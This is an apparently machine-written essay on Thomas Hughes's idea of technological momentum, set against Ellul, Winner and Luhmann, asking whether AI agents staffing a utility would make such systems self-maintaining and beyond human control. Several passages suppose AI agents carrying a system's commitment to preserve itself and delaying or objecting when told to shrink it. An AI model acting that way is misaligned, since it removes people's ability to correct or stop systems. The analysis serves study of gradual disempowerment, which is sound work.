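# Would AI agents turn technological momentum into genuine autonomy?

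## What technological momentum is and why Hughes did not call it autonomy

Technological momentum is the tendency of a mature technical system, such as an electricity supply network, to keep growing in its established direction and to resist change. The American historian Thomas P. Hughes introduced the term in 1969, and by the late 1980s he attributed the tendency mainly to the people and organisations with a stake in the system. In his view, such a system does not run itself, though it can look as if it does. The question is whether his view would still hold if AI agents took over the engineering, managing and lobbying that those people do.

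An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The question bears on gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. Both terms came decades after Hughes's theory, which he developed by studying dynamos, dams and chemical works.

### What belongs to a large technical system

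Hughes trained as an engineer before he turned to European diplomatic history, according to the Society for the History of Technology's page of memorials, *Thomas P. Hughes*. In a mid-1980s interview, American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, he traced his way of thinking to the electrical circuits he had studied as an undergraduate. In a circuit, resistances, capacitors and energy sources all act on one another at the same moment, so no part acts first, and he came to see technology in the same way.

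For Hughes, a large technical system is a network of machines, organisations, laws and people that works as a whole. His usual example was electricity supply. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, lists its parts: turbines and dynamos, high-voltage grids, the management of the utilities, university departments of electrical engineering, investment banks, regulatory agencies and public opinion. He counted the banks and universities as part of the system, not its surroundings, because a change in one part alters the others. For example, a utility that cannot borrow does not build the next power station, and an engineer who has studied only one kind of grid tends to design another like it.

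Hughes compared London with Chicago in the early twentieth century. Chicago had a single consolidated supply with several large stations. Greater London had 65 utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, and a Londoner could use several incompatible supplies in one day. British engineers were trained as well as their American and German colleagues and could buy the same equipment. But a series of acts of Parliament from 1882 onwards confined electrical undertakings to the boundaries of parishes, vestries and counties, so that local governments could regulate them or buy them out. Hughes used the comparison to argue against technological determinism, the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change, because political attachments much older than the dynamo had shaped London's grid.

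### Mass, velocity and direction

In physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and it has a direction. Hughes took the analogy quite literally in *Networks of Power* (1983), his history of electrification in Western society. *Theory and Practice in the Study of Technological Systems* (Shields, 2007) sets out how Hughes defined momentum in each of his works. In the 1983 version, a system's mass consists of its machines, devices, structures and other physical artefacts, its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is its goals. For an electricity supply, the mass would be the stations and cables, the velocity would be the yearly growth in output and territory, and the direction would be something like building ever larger stations to serve ever wider areas.

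In his 1987 essay "The Evolution of Large Technological Systems", Hughes attributed much of this growth to the pursuit of a high load factor, the ratio of a system's average output to its maximum output over a period. (Fandom's *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, a wiki page of reading notes, includes the passage.) A station with enough capacity for the evening peak is partly idle at noon, but interest on the loan that paid for it accrues all day. Managers therefore looked for customers who would use power at other hours, and found more of them by expanding into a wider territory. The system's "velocity" came from many such decisions by people watching their costs.

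In his 1983 book, Hughes described momentum by analogy with physics, giving systems mass, velocity and direction. He added that momentum also arises from people whose professional skills suit the system, and from businesses, government agencies, professional societies and educational institutions. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a commentary on the book, explains how. Engineers have learned one way of approaching the field's problems, manufacturers have built factories for its specialised machines, and investors have sunk their fortunes in the plant. Each has a vested interest in the system because they could lose income, skills, standing or capital if it changed.

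This is why Hughes thought purely technical reforms would often fail. He wrote on the last page of the book that if reformers change only the technical components, these "may snap back into their earlier shape like charged particles in an electromagnetic field". If a government replaces a utility's generators but leaves the training, finance and regulation as they were, the staff will fit the new machines into the old pattern, because it is what they know and what their lenders will fund. The same people can also keep a new technology in a minor role. *Momentum*, an undated introduction to the concept, gives the example of an electricity industry that kept relying on huge central generators while solar and other small-scale generation was proving efficient.

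### The hydrogenation plant at Leuna

Hughes began with a darker case and stronger language in a 1969 article, fourteen years before *Networks of Power*. He asked why IG Farben, the German chemical combine, cooperated so readily with the Nazi government. In December 1933, less than a year after Hitler became chancellor, Farben signed a contract to supply the state with petrol made from coal. Prosecutors at Nuremberg later based a conspiracy charge against Farben officials on that contract, but the tribunal did not uphold the charge. Hughes wanted to add a cause that historians had usually ignored, not to refute the charge.

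Shields's retelling starts in the First World War, when BASF, one of the firms that later merged into Farben, was running the Haber-Bosch process, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure to make ammonia. The company's chemists and engineers had mastered a difficult technique and wanted a new use for it. They found one in coal hydrogenation, which adds hydrogen to the carbon in coal to make liquid fuel. Germany had abundant coal and hardly any crude oil. Stranges (1984), in *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry*, adds that liquid fuels burned more cleanly than coal and held more energy, and that high-pressure hydrogenation was the most advanced German process for making them.

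Farben built its hydrogenation plant at Leuna in 1926. By late 1929 the plant was producing 70,000 tons of petrol a year, which disappointed the executives, and by 1931 it had reached 100,000. Then the depression ruined the market, leaving the company with an expensive plant, a skilled staff and too few buyers. In 1933 a government came to power that wanted fuel for rearmament. Hughes saw in Farben's conduct a determination to keep Leuna running. The Science History Institute's *Not Counting Chemistry* credits the coal hydrogenation works with keeping Germany fighting in the Second World War.

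Hughes summed up the case in language he would later avoid, writing that the technology had gathered great force, "hung heavily upon the corporation that developed it", and so contributed to the fateful decision. To Shields, the passage suggests a company driven by an autonomous power that it neither understood nor controlled. The historian Eugene Ferguson had read it similarly in 1974, taking Hughes to mean that a technological system has its own logic, which leads to a determined outcome.

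The facts of the case support a plainer reading, which Hughes himself supplied. Among the sources of momentum he listed the vested interest in the plant and the proprietary attitude that technical men who had risen into management took towards hydrogenation, both of which are people's motives. A director who dreads writing off Leuna has reason enough to sign a contract with the state, without any push from the technology. This reading also leaves the director answerable for his signature, whereas talk of a force acting on the firm comes close to excusing him. The 1969 article contains both accounts. In his later work, Hughes kept the one based on people's motives and grew steadily more careful with the one about a force.

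### The denial of 1987

*Networks of Power* had already made one correction by attributing momentum to the whole system, including its managers and financiers, rather than to a single technology such as hydrogenation. Hughes went further in his 1987 essay, writing that technological systems, even after long growth and consolidation, "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum". He was distancing himself from the idea of autonomous technology, which the sociologist Jacques Ellul and the political theorist Langdon Winner had made familiar.

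Hughes also changed what he counted as mass, from physical artefacts in 1983 to both technological and organisational components. He now wrote that it arose "especially from the organizations and people committed by various interests to the system". That wording comes from the Fandom extracts, which are wiki notes and no substitute for a published edition, though they give his denial of autonomy in the same words as Shields does. Vested interests, which he had treated alongside the analogy in 1983, were now central to it. Anyone who wants to redirect such a system has to change those interests, which is harder than changing the physical equipment.

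Hughes also attributed momentum to things other than interests. In his last essay on the subject, from 1994, he listed four characteristics of a system with momentum: acquired skill and knowledge, enormous physical structures, special-purpose machines and processes, and organisational bureaucracy. Two of these, the structures and the machines, stay in place whoever has a stake in them. He gave the example of the Muscle Shoals dam in the southern United States, which over the years attracted plans and projects suited to it, rather like a magnetic field. People still had to make those plans and find the money. A system's physical parts make some courses cheaper than others, but people and organisations are the reason anyone follows them.

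### Why the power systems only seemed autonomous

Hughes conceded that the electric power systems of the 1920s and 1930s had appeared autonomous, but he called the appearance deceptive. His account of a system's environment helps explain how that appearance could arise. He used the term for the parts of the world that influence a system but are not under its control.

Hughes observed that systems tend to absorb parts of their environment over time, which removes sources of uncertainty. *Momentum* uses the airline industry as an example. An airline depends on food suppliers, unionized pilots, the city where its airport is located, and the weather. Managers can't control the weather, but large companies do buy smaller suppliers and try to control the unions. Shields explains that managers deal with the remaining uncertainty inside the system through bureaucracy, routine and deskilling. Hughes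 called a system that has fully absorbed its environment closed, and one that is still subject to outside influence open.

In 1890, an observer could watch a town council block a power station or a bank refuse a loan. By the 1920s, many of the bodies that had once constrained utilities were partners in their growth, and the system was so nearly closed that its growth seemed to come only from within. In 1994, Hughes illustrated this change with EBASCO, an American holding company for electric utilities. Society shaped the company at first, but as EBASCO gathered momentum it increasingly shaped society, until only an event on the scale of the Great Depression could break or deflect its power. Yet absorbing the environment had also brought more people into the system, which was full of managers, financiers and engineers who had reasons to want it to grow.

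After the Second World War the same systems slowed. Hughes blamed reverse salients, components that fall behind the rest of an advancing system and hold it back. He took the phrase from accounts of the battle of Verdun. Difficult reverse salients appeared in the 1950s, and he credited the historian Richard Hirsh with drawing his attention to the stasis of the postwar utilities. Devices for making generating equipment more efficient were yielding less, the supply of oil changed, and environmental groups grew. Utility managers, above all in the United States, had wrongly assumed that nuclear reactors would fit the established pattern of growth. Shields fairly complains that the 1987 essay never specifies which reverse salients nuclear power brought with it. Hughes had named one in the American Heritage interview, the lack of a settled way to deal with nuclear waste.

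The slowdown shows that the power systems were not unstoppable, and Hughes added other cases over the years. Petrol shortages altered the design of cars, the accident at Three Mile Island set back nuclear power, and carmakers had to respond to demands for better mileage and less pollution. He concluded in 1994 that momentum is not irresistible. But something that runs itself can still meet obstacles, as any animal does in a drought, so the slowdown alone is compatible with a good deal of autonomy. Hughes's denial of autonomy rests mainly on his other claim, that people and organisations with something to lose held the systems on course, and that claim depends on who does the work.

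Shields questions Hughes's motives. The 1987 essay appeared in a volume on the social construction of technology, the school which holds that the interests of social groups shape what engineers build, and Hughes left momentum until the very end. He may have been playing down his most deterministic idea in front of his fellow contributors. That is probably partly right, but he held the conviction before the volume appeared. In the interview Hughes said that technology has "a tremendous momentum" and that he preferred to think of it as "something we have done". He saw no conflict between the two remarks. People had made the systems, often long before and with other aims, and their successors had to live under what he called the burden of technological history.

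A more serious weakness is that Hughes never gave a way to measure momentum. In 1994 he declined to define it and offered examples instead. If the only sign of momentum is that a system keeps going, momentum can't explain why it keeps going. Shields proposes a "momentum profile" as a remedy. It records how much momentum a system has relative to comparable systems and to its own past, which goals it serves, and which forces are increasing or reducing it. His trial run on American air travel relies on words like "large" and "relatively constant", so it is more a checklist than a measurement. The theory is stronger where it identifies the carriers of momentum, because a historian can check whether a utility's engineers had skills that were worth little elsewhere, how much its bondholders stood to lose, and what its executives did when a rival technology appeared.

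The people who help carry a system's momentum do more than hold an interest in it. In the 1987 essay, according to the Fandom extracts, Hughes wrote that besides inventing and designing technological systems, people have the crucial function of completing the feedback loop between a system's performance and its goal, and so correcting its errors. A thermostat can hold a temperature, but someone still has to notice when that temperature is wrong for the people in the building and reset the dial. Hughes did allow machines a share in control, since he drew a system's boundary at the limits of what "artifactual and human operators" control between them. But he gave the task of comparing results with goals to people, and AI agents would take over that task, among others, if they came to staff such a system.

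## Four meanings of autonomy for a technical system

Hughes denied that technological systems become autonomous, but he did not say what an autonomous one would be like. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) starts from the political meaning of the word, in which to be autonomous is to govern oneself, free of any external law or force. For a technology, he reasons, the external law would be human will, so an autonomous technology would be one that human will does not govern. This can come about in several ways. People might leave a machine to work by itself, play no part in its upkeep, no longer care about its goals, or try to stop it and fail.

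Operational autonomy means acting without step-by-step human supervision. A thermostat switches the boiler on while the household sleeps. But it can't repair itself, somebody chose the temperature it holds, and anyone can turn the dial.

Self-maintenance means that a system's own operation renews the parts and conditions it needs. Yeast in a brewer's vat does this when its cells build their walls and enzymes from what is in the vat. Yet the brewer can check the vat at every stage, decides what the fermentation is for, and can end it with enough heat.

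Self-direction means having goals that no person currently sets or endorses. Suppose a landowner left a fixed sum to supply a village with candles, and everyone concerned now finds the purpose silly. The fund has a goal that nobody endorses, but trustees still make every purchase, each purchase shrinks the fund, and a court would change the terms if anybody asked.

A technical system is independent of human control when it continues on its course even though the people affected, or those formally in charge, try to change that course. A lorry whose brakes have failed on a hill is independent in this sense for a minute or so, even though its driver is still at the wheel and the lorry neither renews its parts nor has goals.

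Each of these cases has one kind of autonomy and lacks the other three, so none of the four entails any other. Still, it is easy to mistake evidence of one for evidence of another. An AI agent that runs a substation for a month with nobody watching has shown operational autonomy, but this doesn't establish whether its owner could switch it off.

### Ellul's self-augmenting technique

The best-known case for autonomous technology predates Hughes's denial. Ellul (1980) argues in *The Technological System* that technology "ultimately depends only on itself". His subject was "technique", his term for every rational method people use to be efficient, in offices and schools as much as in factories.

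Ellul did not think technique was all-powerful. He compared it to a sovereign state, which is constrained by other states but not ruled by them. A government or a shortage of money can hold a technology back, but he thought a government that defied technical requirements would lose in the end. In one of his examples, the Peruvian government asked Soviet experts in 1968 about mining the copper at Cuajone. They reported that only the United States had the technology and advised Peru to give the Americans the work. Ellul concludes that technical means, not ideologies, decide such matters. But Peru could also have left the copper in the ground, as he grants, so technique determined only how to mine it.

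Ellul calls this mechanism self-augmentation. The technological system grows as if by an internal force and without decisive human intervention, though in his account people do all the work. They have grown up with technology, admire it and look for improvements in their own trades, and their separate efforts add up to growth that nobody planned. He compares this to a market, which has its own laws even though no one sets out to create it. He also cites NASA's planning after the political cutback of 1970, when he says the planners reconsidered everything except whether to continue.

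Winner restates the argument by saying that technique will expand rapidly if three conditions hold: people everywhere are willing to seek and use innovations, every technical field has an organised body of people working in it, and there is a stock of existing devices and methods to combine. The anthropologist A. L. Kroeber had collected supporting evidence that two or more people working separately have often made the same invention at about the same time. So if Bell had not produced the telephone in 1876, Gray or somebody else would have done so within a year or two.

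Winner defends Ellul's ambition but thinks he gets important facts wrong. Ellul treats science and technique as the same thing. He describes discovery as a smooth accumulation, though historians have found conflict and sharp changes of direction, and he overlooks the difference between inventing a device and putting it to use. *Technique and Control*, a book on Ellul from Athabasca University Press, adds that he tends to play down the role of governments and businesses in innovation. The Allies' need for accurate artillery calculations drove the early development of the computer, and the US Department of Defense developed the network that became the internet. Hughes would have started with those organisations and their goals.

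Ellul's argument requires independence from human control, since he claims that politics cannot redirect technique for long. It also requires self-maintenance, in which people are among the parts that the system trains and replaces. It does not require operational autonomy, because people may supervise every step. Nor does it require self-direction, because the people he describes enthusiastically endorse the growth of technique. *Notas sobre a noção de sistema técnico* (Kasper, 2009) also quotes a passage from Ellul's 1954 book in which technique pursues no goal.

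Kasper also notes that Hughes's systems are large but bounded, whereas Ellul's single system includes every technique. Ellul could therefore be right that technology as a whole is autonomous even if a determined government could break up any particular power company. A particular company could also be autonomous even if technology as a whole is not, and this possibility is more relevant here because AI agents would staff particular companies.

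On one point Ellul came close to Hughes, who had given people the task of comparing a system's results with its goals. Ellul held that the technological system cannot by itself correct the harm it does to things outside it, such as a river or a town. Computers could record much of the damage, but a person had to carry that information back to the source of the process and act on it. Ellul admitted that this need for an outsider runs counter to autonomy. If AI agents took over that work, they would provide the internal correction that he said the system lacked.

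### Drift and reverse adaptation

Winner is more cautious than Ellul and splits the idea of autonomous technology into several processes. One is technological drift, in which people adopt many technologies for narrow reasons and the combined results go beyond what anyone foresaw or controls.

Winner takes an example from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. A schoolteacher brought the first snowmobile to the district and used it for fishing trips. In the 1960s the herders adopted snowmobiles, which let them do the annual round-up in a single operation. They gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact, so the reindeer went wild again. Fewer calves were born, possibly because the mechanised round-ups strained the pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals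 and leave herding. A highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal. Winner says the Skolts knew exactly what they were doing when they bought snowmobiles, but in another sense were caught unawares by what followed.

He calls this kind of change voluntary determinism. People accept in advance that an innovation will do more than they intend, and they call the accumulated surprises progress. He also describes a simpler pressure, the technological imperative, which is that anyone who wants the results of a technology must also supply everything it needs to work. A country that has chosen to run its kitchens and hospitals on electricity has to build power stations, and the choice is hard to reconsider once people's lives depend on electricity.

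A stronger claim is that people adjust their ends to fit the available means, which Winner calls reverse adaptation. In American schools, he reports, pupils spent much of their final year practising for multiple-choice entrance examinations, and teachers neglected writing because the examinations did not measure it. Schools had begun to fit education to a test that was supposed to serve it. Kasper gives an example from electricity supply, where producers looking for off-peak customers promoted electricity in the home. Many household appliances thus met a need of the supply system, though the families who bought them felt the need as their own.

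Large organisations can do the same to the institutions meant to control them. They buy up their suppliers, dictate prices to smaller firms and sign long contracts, so they face less market pressure. They also influence elections and legislation, and Winner cites railways, oil companies and public utilities that historically controlled the agencies supposed to regulate them. Hughes had described much the same absorption of the environment, and took it as a reason to look for the managers and financiers responsible. Winner looks instead at how the organisations' purposes change. When a company's original purpose becomes an obstacle to its growth, its managers may change that purpose.

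Drift requires only a weak form of independence from human control, in which nobody controls the outcome and it tends in no particular direction. Reverse adaptation requires a stronger form, because the people formally in charge lose the power or the desire to change course. It also exposes a problem with the definition of self-direction above. If a utility advertises electric heating until its customers want nothing else, the customers endorse its goal, so the system does not count as self-directing. But because the utility's advertising produced that endorsement, it is poor evidence that the customers are directing the system.

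### The objection that people still make every decision

Winner takes seriously the objection that modernisation is the work of modernisers and industrialisation the work of industrialists. He quotes a sharp version of it from Seymour Melman, a critic of the Pentagon: "Men may be captives, but only of other men." Melman worried that if people believe a weapons system controls them, they stop looking for the officials who keep ordering the weapons. Hughes's case of the Leuna plant raised the same problem about the responsibility of company directors.

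Winner replies that nobody in this tradition has claimed that the car literally drives itself. He accepts that there is a driver, but argues that the driver's relation to the car differs from what ordinary talk of using a tool suggests.

One meaning concerns people whose refusal would make no difference. In 1945 the physicist Werner Heisenberg, then a prisoner of the Allies, heard about the bombing of Hiroshima with Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission. Heisenberg argued that Hahn bore no special guilt, because Fermi or Joliot might have made the discovery a few years later. Winner takes this as a case of people who are free in one respect and constrained in another, since Hahn could have stopped his own work but could not have kept fission from becoming known.

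In his other argument, Winner distinguishes choosing from adapting. The shipowner Aristotle Onassis decided to build supertankers, and his designers chose their shape. But if a badly built tanker breaks up and fouls a coast, the causes include decades of small adjustments to cheap oil, larger ships and lax rules. Winner remarks, "We do not remember having been consulted," and it would be odd to say that the people on the beach, or anyone else, chose all that.

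These arguments show that individual decisions often give little control over the whole. They are a good answer to the view that deciding each step means controlling the process, but they don't count against Hughes's position. Heisenberg's excuse works only because another physicist was willing to do the experiment. If every physicist had refused, there would have been no discovery. Winner himself describes a case in which a group did stop. In 1974 and 1975 an international group of molecular biologists halted part of their research on DNA because of its possible dangers. The moratorium was short, and Winner mentions it to show how rare such things are, but it also shows that researchers could stop the work by acting together.

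### Self-production in cells and societies

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s to describe what distinguishes living things from machines. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and those components keep the network going and form its boundary. Their standard example is the cell. Its chemical reactions make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory is also a production network, but it isn't autopoietic because it makes cars rather than the parts of the factory itself.

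The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann applied the idea to society. Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, quotes his definition of an autopoietic system as one that generates every operation it needs from its own earlier operations and can import none from outside. For Luhmann, the operations of a society are communications, and human beings are part of its environment. In a legal system, for example, each judgment relies on earlier judgments, and later ones will rely on it. A judge's private thoughts become part of the law only when they appear in a ruling, and the law continues after the judge retires.

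Luhmann did not extend this to technology. He regarded a mere instrument as a "trivial machine" that cannot create or maintain itself. He allowed, however, that complex technologies can behave in ways their operators do not expect, and that people then control them by adding more technology. According to Lovasz, André Reichel has since argued that technology as a whole does qualify. In Reichel's view, its operations follow their own distinction between what works and what fails, and engineers can only "irritate" the system from outside. Lovasz is sympathetic but concedes that it is hard to say seriously that a power station communicates.

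This approach has a more serious drawback for the question about AI agents, because a system can be self-producing in Luhmann's sense and still need people to keep it running. He puts people outside the system by definition, but he never suggested that communications would go on without anyone taking part in them. A legal system, for example, would stop if its judges and clerks stopped working.

Closure of constraints is more useful here. Alvaro Moreno, Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, who work on the theory and philosophy of biology, developed it to explain how organisms maintain themselves. A constraint shapes a process without being used up by it while the process runs. A blood vessel, for instance, channels oxygen to the tissues and is much the same afterward. Over months and years it wears, and cells rebuild it using oxygen that the vessels delivered. A set of constraints is closed when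 each depends on at least one other in the set for its production or upkeep and helps to produce or maintain at least one other. The organism still takes in food and air, because closure applies to the constraints, not to matter or energy.

To apply the idea to an electricity supply, we can trace what each part depends on. A transformer shapes the flow of current without being used up, but it eventually fails and a repair crew replaces it. A college trains the crew, and the college runs on the utility's electricity. These dependencies form a closed loop, and two of its links, the crew and the college, consist of people.

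### Whether replaceable people are enough

An established utility recruits, trains and pays its staff, and replaces them when they retire. One could argue that it already maintains itself, as a cell does while its molecules come and go. Kasper comes close to this view. The investors in an electricity company want profit and its customers want light, but both interests are served by keeping the system running, so he suggests that the system's overall goal can be identified with its own continuation. He also cites Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who held that whatever serves as an element in a machine is an element of the machine, even if it is made of flesh and blood.

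Against this, Kasper quotes the sociologist Gabriel Tarde, who observed that the people who make up an institution belong to it with only part of their being and could exist without it, though it could not exist without them. Hughes likewise accepted that the people in a system have a degree of freedom that its artefacts lack. An engineer can go home, join a rival or vote for a party that wants to break up the company. A wall persists by itself, but Kasper points out that knowledge and organisation last only because people constantly reproduce them through training.

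A system that renews itself through replaceable people is self-maintaining in a broad sense. So were the utilities of the 1920s, and Hughes was right to deny that they were autonomous. AI agents would make a difference only if they made a system self-maintaining in a narrow sense, able to renew itself without depending on people who could refuse to take part.

### Five cases compared

The table applies the four senses to systems that people might call autonomous for different reasons. The last row describes a hypothetical electricity utility in which AI agents do the engineering, managing, financing and lobbying.

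| Case | Operational autonomy | Self-maintenance | Self-direction | Independence from human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, for one task | No | No | No |
| Self-spreading computer worm | Yes | Partly: it copies itself, but onto machines that people maintain | Only if its author no longer wants what it does | For a time |
| Corporation that has replaced all its founders | No | In the broad sense | No, if its owners or directors endorse its goals | Partly |
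| Charitable trust bound by a dead founder's terms | No | In the broad sense, while the endowment lasts | Yes, if nobody now endorses the terms | From its trustees, but not from the courts |
| Utility staffed by AI agents | Yes | In the narrow sense only if it needs no people for parts, fuel or repairs | Not necessarily | Unsettled |

The worm comes closest to the popular picture of a runaway machine. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one that spread much faster than he had intended. A friend sent out instructions for him on how to stop it, but the clogged network delayed them until it was too late to help. For a few hours the worm kept spreading against Morris's wishes. Yet it ran on computers that other people had built and powered, and administrators removed it by disconnecting and cleaning those machines.

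A corporation without its founders shows how little turnover proves. Every original member has gone and the business continues, which can look like a life of its own. But at any given moment its present directors and staff are doing the work and could do something else. (Whether a group of people can count as an agent in its own right is a separate matter.)

The trust's goal outlives the person who set it, and the trustees may have a legal duty to pursue it even if they all think it foolish. In English and American law, however, a court can alter the terms of a charitable trust when they become impossible or impracticable to carry out. The trust is independent of one group of people because another group enforces its terms. An AI-staffed utility might be in a similar position if its agents followed instructions that no living director had written, but the agents might then be the ones enforcing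 those instructions.

### Genuine autonomy and the withdrawal test

To overturn Hughes's denial, a system would need both self-maintenance in the narrow sense and independence from human control. Neither is enough alone. The yeast renews itself, but the brewer can still kill it. The lorry is out of its driver's control only until the road levels out, and Hughes's power systems resisted reformers only as long as people with something to lose kept working for them. Operational autonomy matters as a means, since AI agents cannot replace a staff if people have to supervise every step. Self-direction is not required. A utility would be autonomous enough to worry about if it pursued a goal that its directors still approved of, and neither they nor anyone else could change it.

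The withdrawal test, which none of these authors proposed, checks for self-maintenance in the narrow sense, meaning whether the system would keep going if the people in it stopped cooperating. To apply it to a utility, one lists the roles that sustain it, such as repairing lines, buying fuel, lending money and dealing with the regulator, and works out what would fail, and how soon, if the people in each role stopped. A 1920s utility would fail quickly because nobody would stoke the boilers. If AI agents held most of the roles, the result would depend on which roles people still filled.

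Winner's preface contains something like the political version of this. He recalls the student activist Mario Savio speaking on the steps of Sproul Hall at Berkeley in December 1964. Savio told the crowd that when the operation of the machine becomes odious enough, "you can't even passively take part", and urged them to put their bodies on the gears and make it stop. The withdrawal test covers only refusing to take part, not obstructing the machinery. A court order or sabotage could still stop a system that had survived the departure of all its staff, so passing the test doesn't prove that a system is independent of human control.

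The result also depends on who withdraws and how long the system must last. There is no neutral way to set either condition, so any verdict has to state both. A large dam holds back water for years after its operators leave, while a coal-fired station without deliveries stops when its stockpile runs out. A utility might pass if only its own employees withdrew and fail if the makers of its transformers and computer chips also withdrew.

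A system can also fail the test without people having real power over it, since they would have to withdraw together and be able to bear the consequences. Ellul saw this in the automated factories of the 1970s. He wrote that such a plant is in no way alive and cannot run without a trained human being. But that person also has to be someone who will not sabotage it or go on strike, because the damage to everyone would be too great.

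## The argument from AI staff to self-maintaining systems

If AI agents could do the job of the trained person in Ellul's automated factory, and the jobs around it, the factory might not need anyone's cooperation. Hughes's account of momentum extends the worry to whole systems. In 1983 he denied that evolving systems are "driverless vehicles carrying society to destinations unknown". Hirsh and Sovacool quote this line in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* to support their view that people remain at the core of such systems. The argument below accepts that people have directed these systems so far, and considers what follows if AI agents replace them.

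1. A large technical system persists because people in sustaining roles, such as engineers, managers, financiers and lobbyists, carry it.
2. AI agents can fill those roles.
3. The commitment to preserve the system passes to the agents with the work.
4. Nothing else that the system needs leaves people able to stop it.

Therefore, once AI agents fill those roles, the system's momentum becomes self-maintaining in the narrow sense that the system no longer needs people who could refuse to take part.

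Premise 2 is only that agents can do the work, so the conclusion applies to a system whose owners have handed that work over to them. Premise 3 is needed because Hughes's engineers kept the turbines running and also opposed people who wanted a different kind of power station. An agent that did the repairs but had no stake in the outcome would keep the system running only until somebody told it to stop. Premise 4 covers what the staff do not supply, such as fuel, transformers and paying customers, since people who control any of these could stop the system by withholding it. Like the withdrawal test, the argument establishes self-maintenance at most, not independence from human control.

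Each premise needs different evidence. Historians can test premise 1. If people keep a system on its course, it should change course when they defect, even if its machines are intact, and it should return to its old form when they rebuild it after a war or a flood. The best evidence for premise 2 would be trials in which agents do a utility's engineering, budgeting or lobbying for months without supervision. High scores on short skill tests are weaker evidence, because a power station needs staff every day for decades. To test premise 3, researchers could tell agents that run a system to shrink it or hand it to a rival, and record whether they comply, delay or object. Testing premise 4 requires a list of what the system takes from outside, who could withhold each item, and how long the system could manage without it.

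### The American utilities as a test of premise 1

Hughes wrote in *American Genesis* (1989) that the system builders of the early twentieth century set up large bureaucracies of labourers and white-collar workers to tend their systems. According to Hirsh and Sovacool, many other people came to have a stake in the growth of American electricity supply.

Some of these people were supposed to restrain the utilities. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, argued for government oversight of the industry. He expected it to legitimise the companies' monopolies, lower their borrowing costs and protect them from takeover by city governments. State regulators then gave the utilities an almost certain income, and had few resources to challenge the companies' lawyers. Bankers profited from lending to the utilities, and manufacturers from selling them ever larger turbines. Universities,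 starting with MIT and Cornell, set up degree programmes in electrical engineering. Customers bought more power as the price fell.

This support broke down after about 1970. Steam turbines had stopped getting more efficient, the largest units had frequent defects, and fuel prices rose sharply in 1973. In 1978 Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act, and an obscure part of it encouraged small plants that produce both electricity and useful heat. The owners of these plants proved able to compete with the utilities, and financiers, equipment makers and universities found new opportunities in serving these new competitors. Companies other than utilities controlled 1.5 per cent of American generating capacity in 1992 and 34.7 per cent in 2003.

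That is roughly what premise 1 predicts. The big stations and transmission lines were still standing, but many of the people who had helped build more of them had found other partners, and the system changed direction. The case doesn't isolate people's loyalties as the cause, though, because the turbines stopped improving before the bankers moved on, and the bankers moved on because small plants had become a good investment. The system also went on supplying electricity under new rules, so the episode is better evidence that people maintain a system's direction than that they maintain its existence.

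Hughes found the same attachment to an established direction in manufacturing. Elmer Sperry, whose biography he wrote, invented a compass that worked inside iron ships. According to Hughes, Sperry seldom found an established firm willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested heavily, and he often had to create a new company along with the new device. Other people's skill, knowledge and capital stood in his way, and he got around them by recruiting different people.

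### What machines, capital and standards carry

Premise 1 leaves out the structures and special-purpose machines that Hughes also counted among the characteristics of momentum. Economists have a related idea called path dependence, in which a choice changes the surroundings so much that nobody can go back to the rejected alternatives. *Momentum* gives the example of the private car in the United States. Americans built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport, and the dense cities that buses and trolleys once served well no longer exist. People who live in those suburbs drive to work even if they have no vested interest in the car industry.

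Sunk capital, money the owner has spent and can't recover, has a similar effect. Suppose an old power station costs 4 cents to run for each unit of electricity. A new one would cost 3 cents to run, plus 2 cents to repay the cost of building it. The old station's construction costs are the same whether it stays open or closes, so the owner compares 4 cents with 5 and keeps it open.

A technical standard can keep a system from changing even when no one defends it. If every motor in a city runs on current of one frequency, a supplier who wants to switch to another has to persuade all the owners to replace their motors at about the same time.

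People still caused much of this, and some of an old plant's advantage comes from lobbying. Hirsh and Sovacool note that owners of old coal-fired stations won an exemption from the 1970 Clean Air Act, which often made those stations cheaper to run than new ones. When California opened its electricity market to competition, the utilities won the right to charge customers for expensive plants that would be worth little in the new market.

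Structures and standards also need upkeep. Lines fall down, loans come due, and a standard has no effect unless somebody builds equipment to it. Premise 1 is defensible if modified to say that machines, capital and standards make the established course easy to continue, while people renew all three and are the only carriers able to refuse.

This modification makes the rest of the argument somewhat easier to defend. If the established course is already cheap, AI staff need less commitment of their own to stay on it. An agent told only to minimise costs would keep the old power station open. But the modification also means that agents would change less, because people already had limited power to redirect systems held in place by suburbs and frequencies.

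### People as brakes

Mokyr's *Technological Inertia in Economic History* attributes much of the resistance to new techniques to vested interests whose assets the techniques put at risk. A vested interest that sustains one system can therefore obstruct its successor. People can also slow the system that employs them, because a utility that depends on its engineers is limited by what they refuse to do.

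Sometimes workers restrain a system only by raising its costs. Valenzuela-Stookey (2025) points out in *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* that workers have preferences about their tasks and machines do not. An employer can't observe those preferences directly, so it has to offer terms that lead workers to reveal them. If most engineers dislike working on a certain kind of power station, a utility must pay more to staff it and may build fewer.

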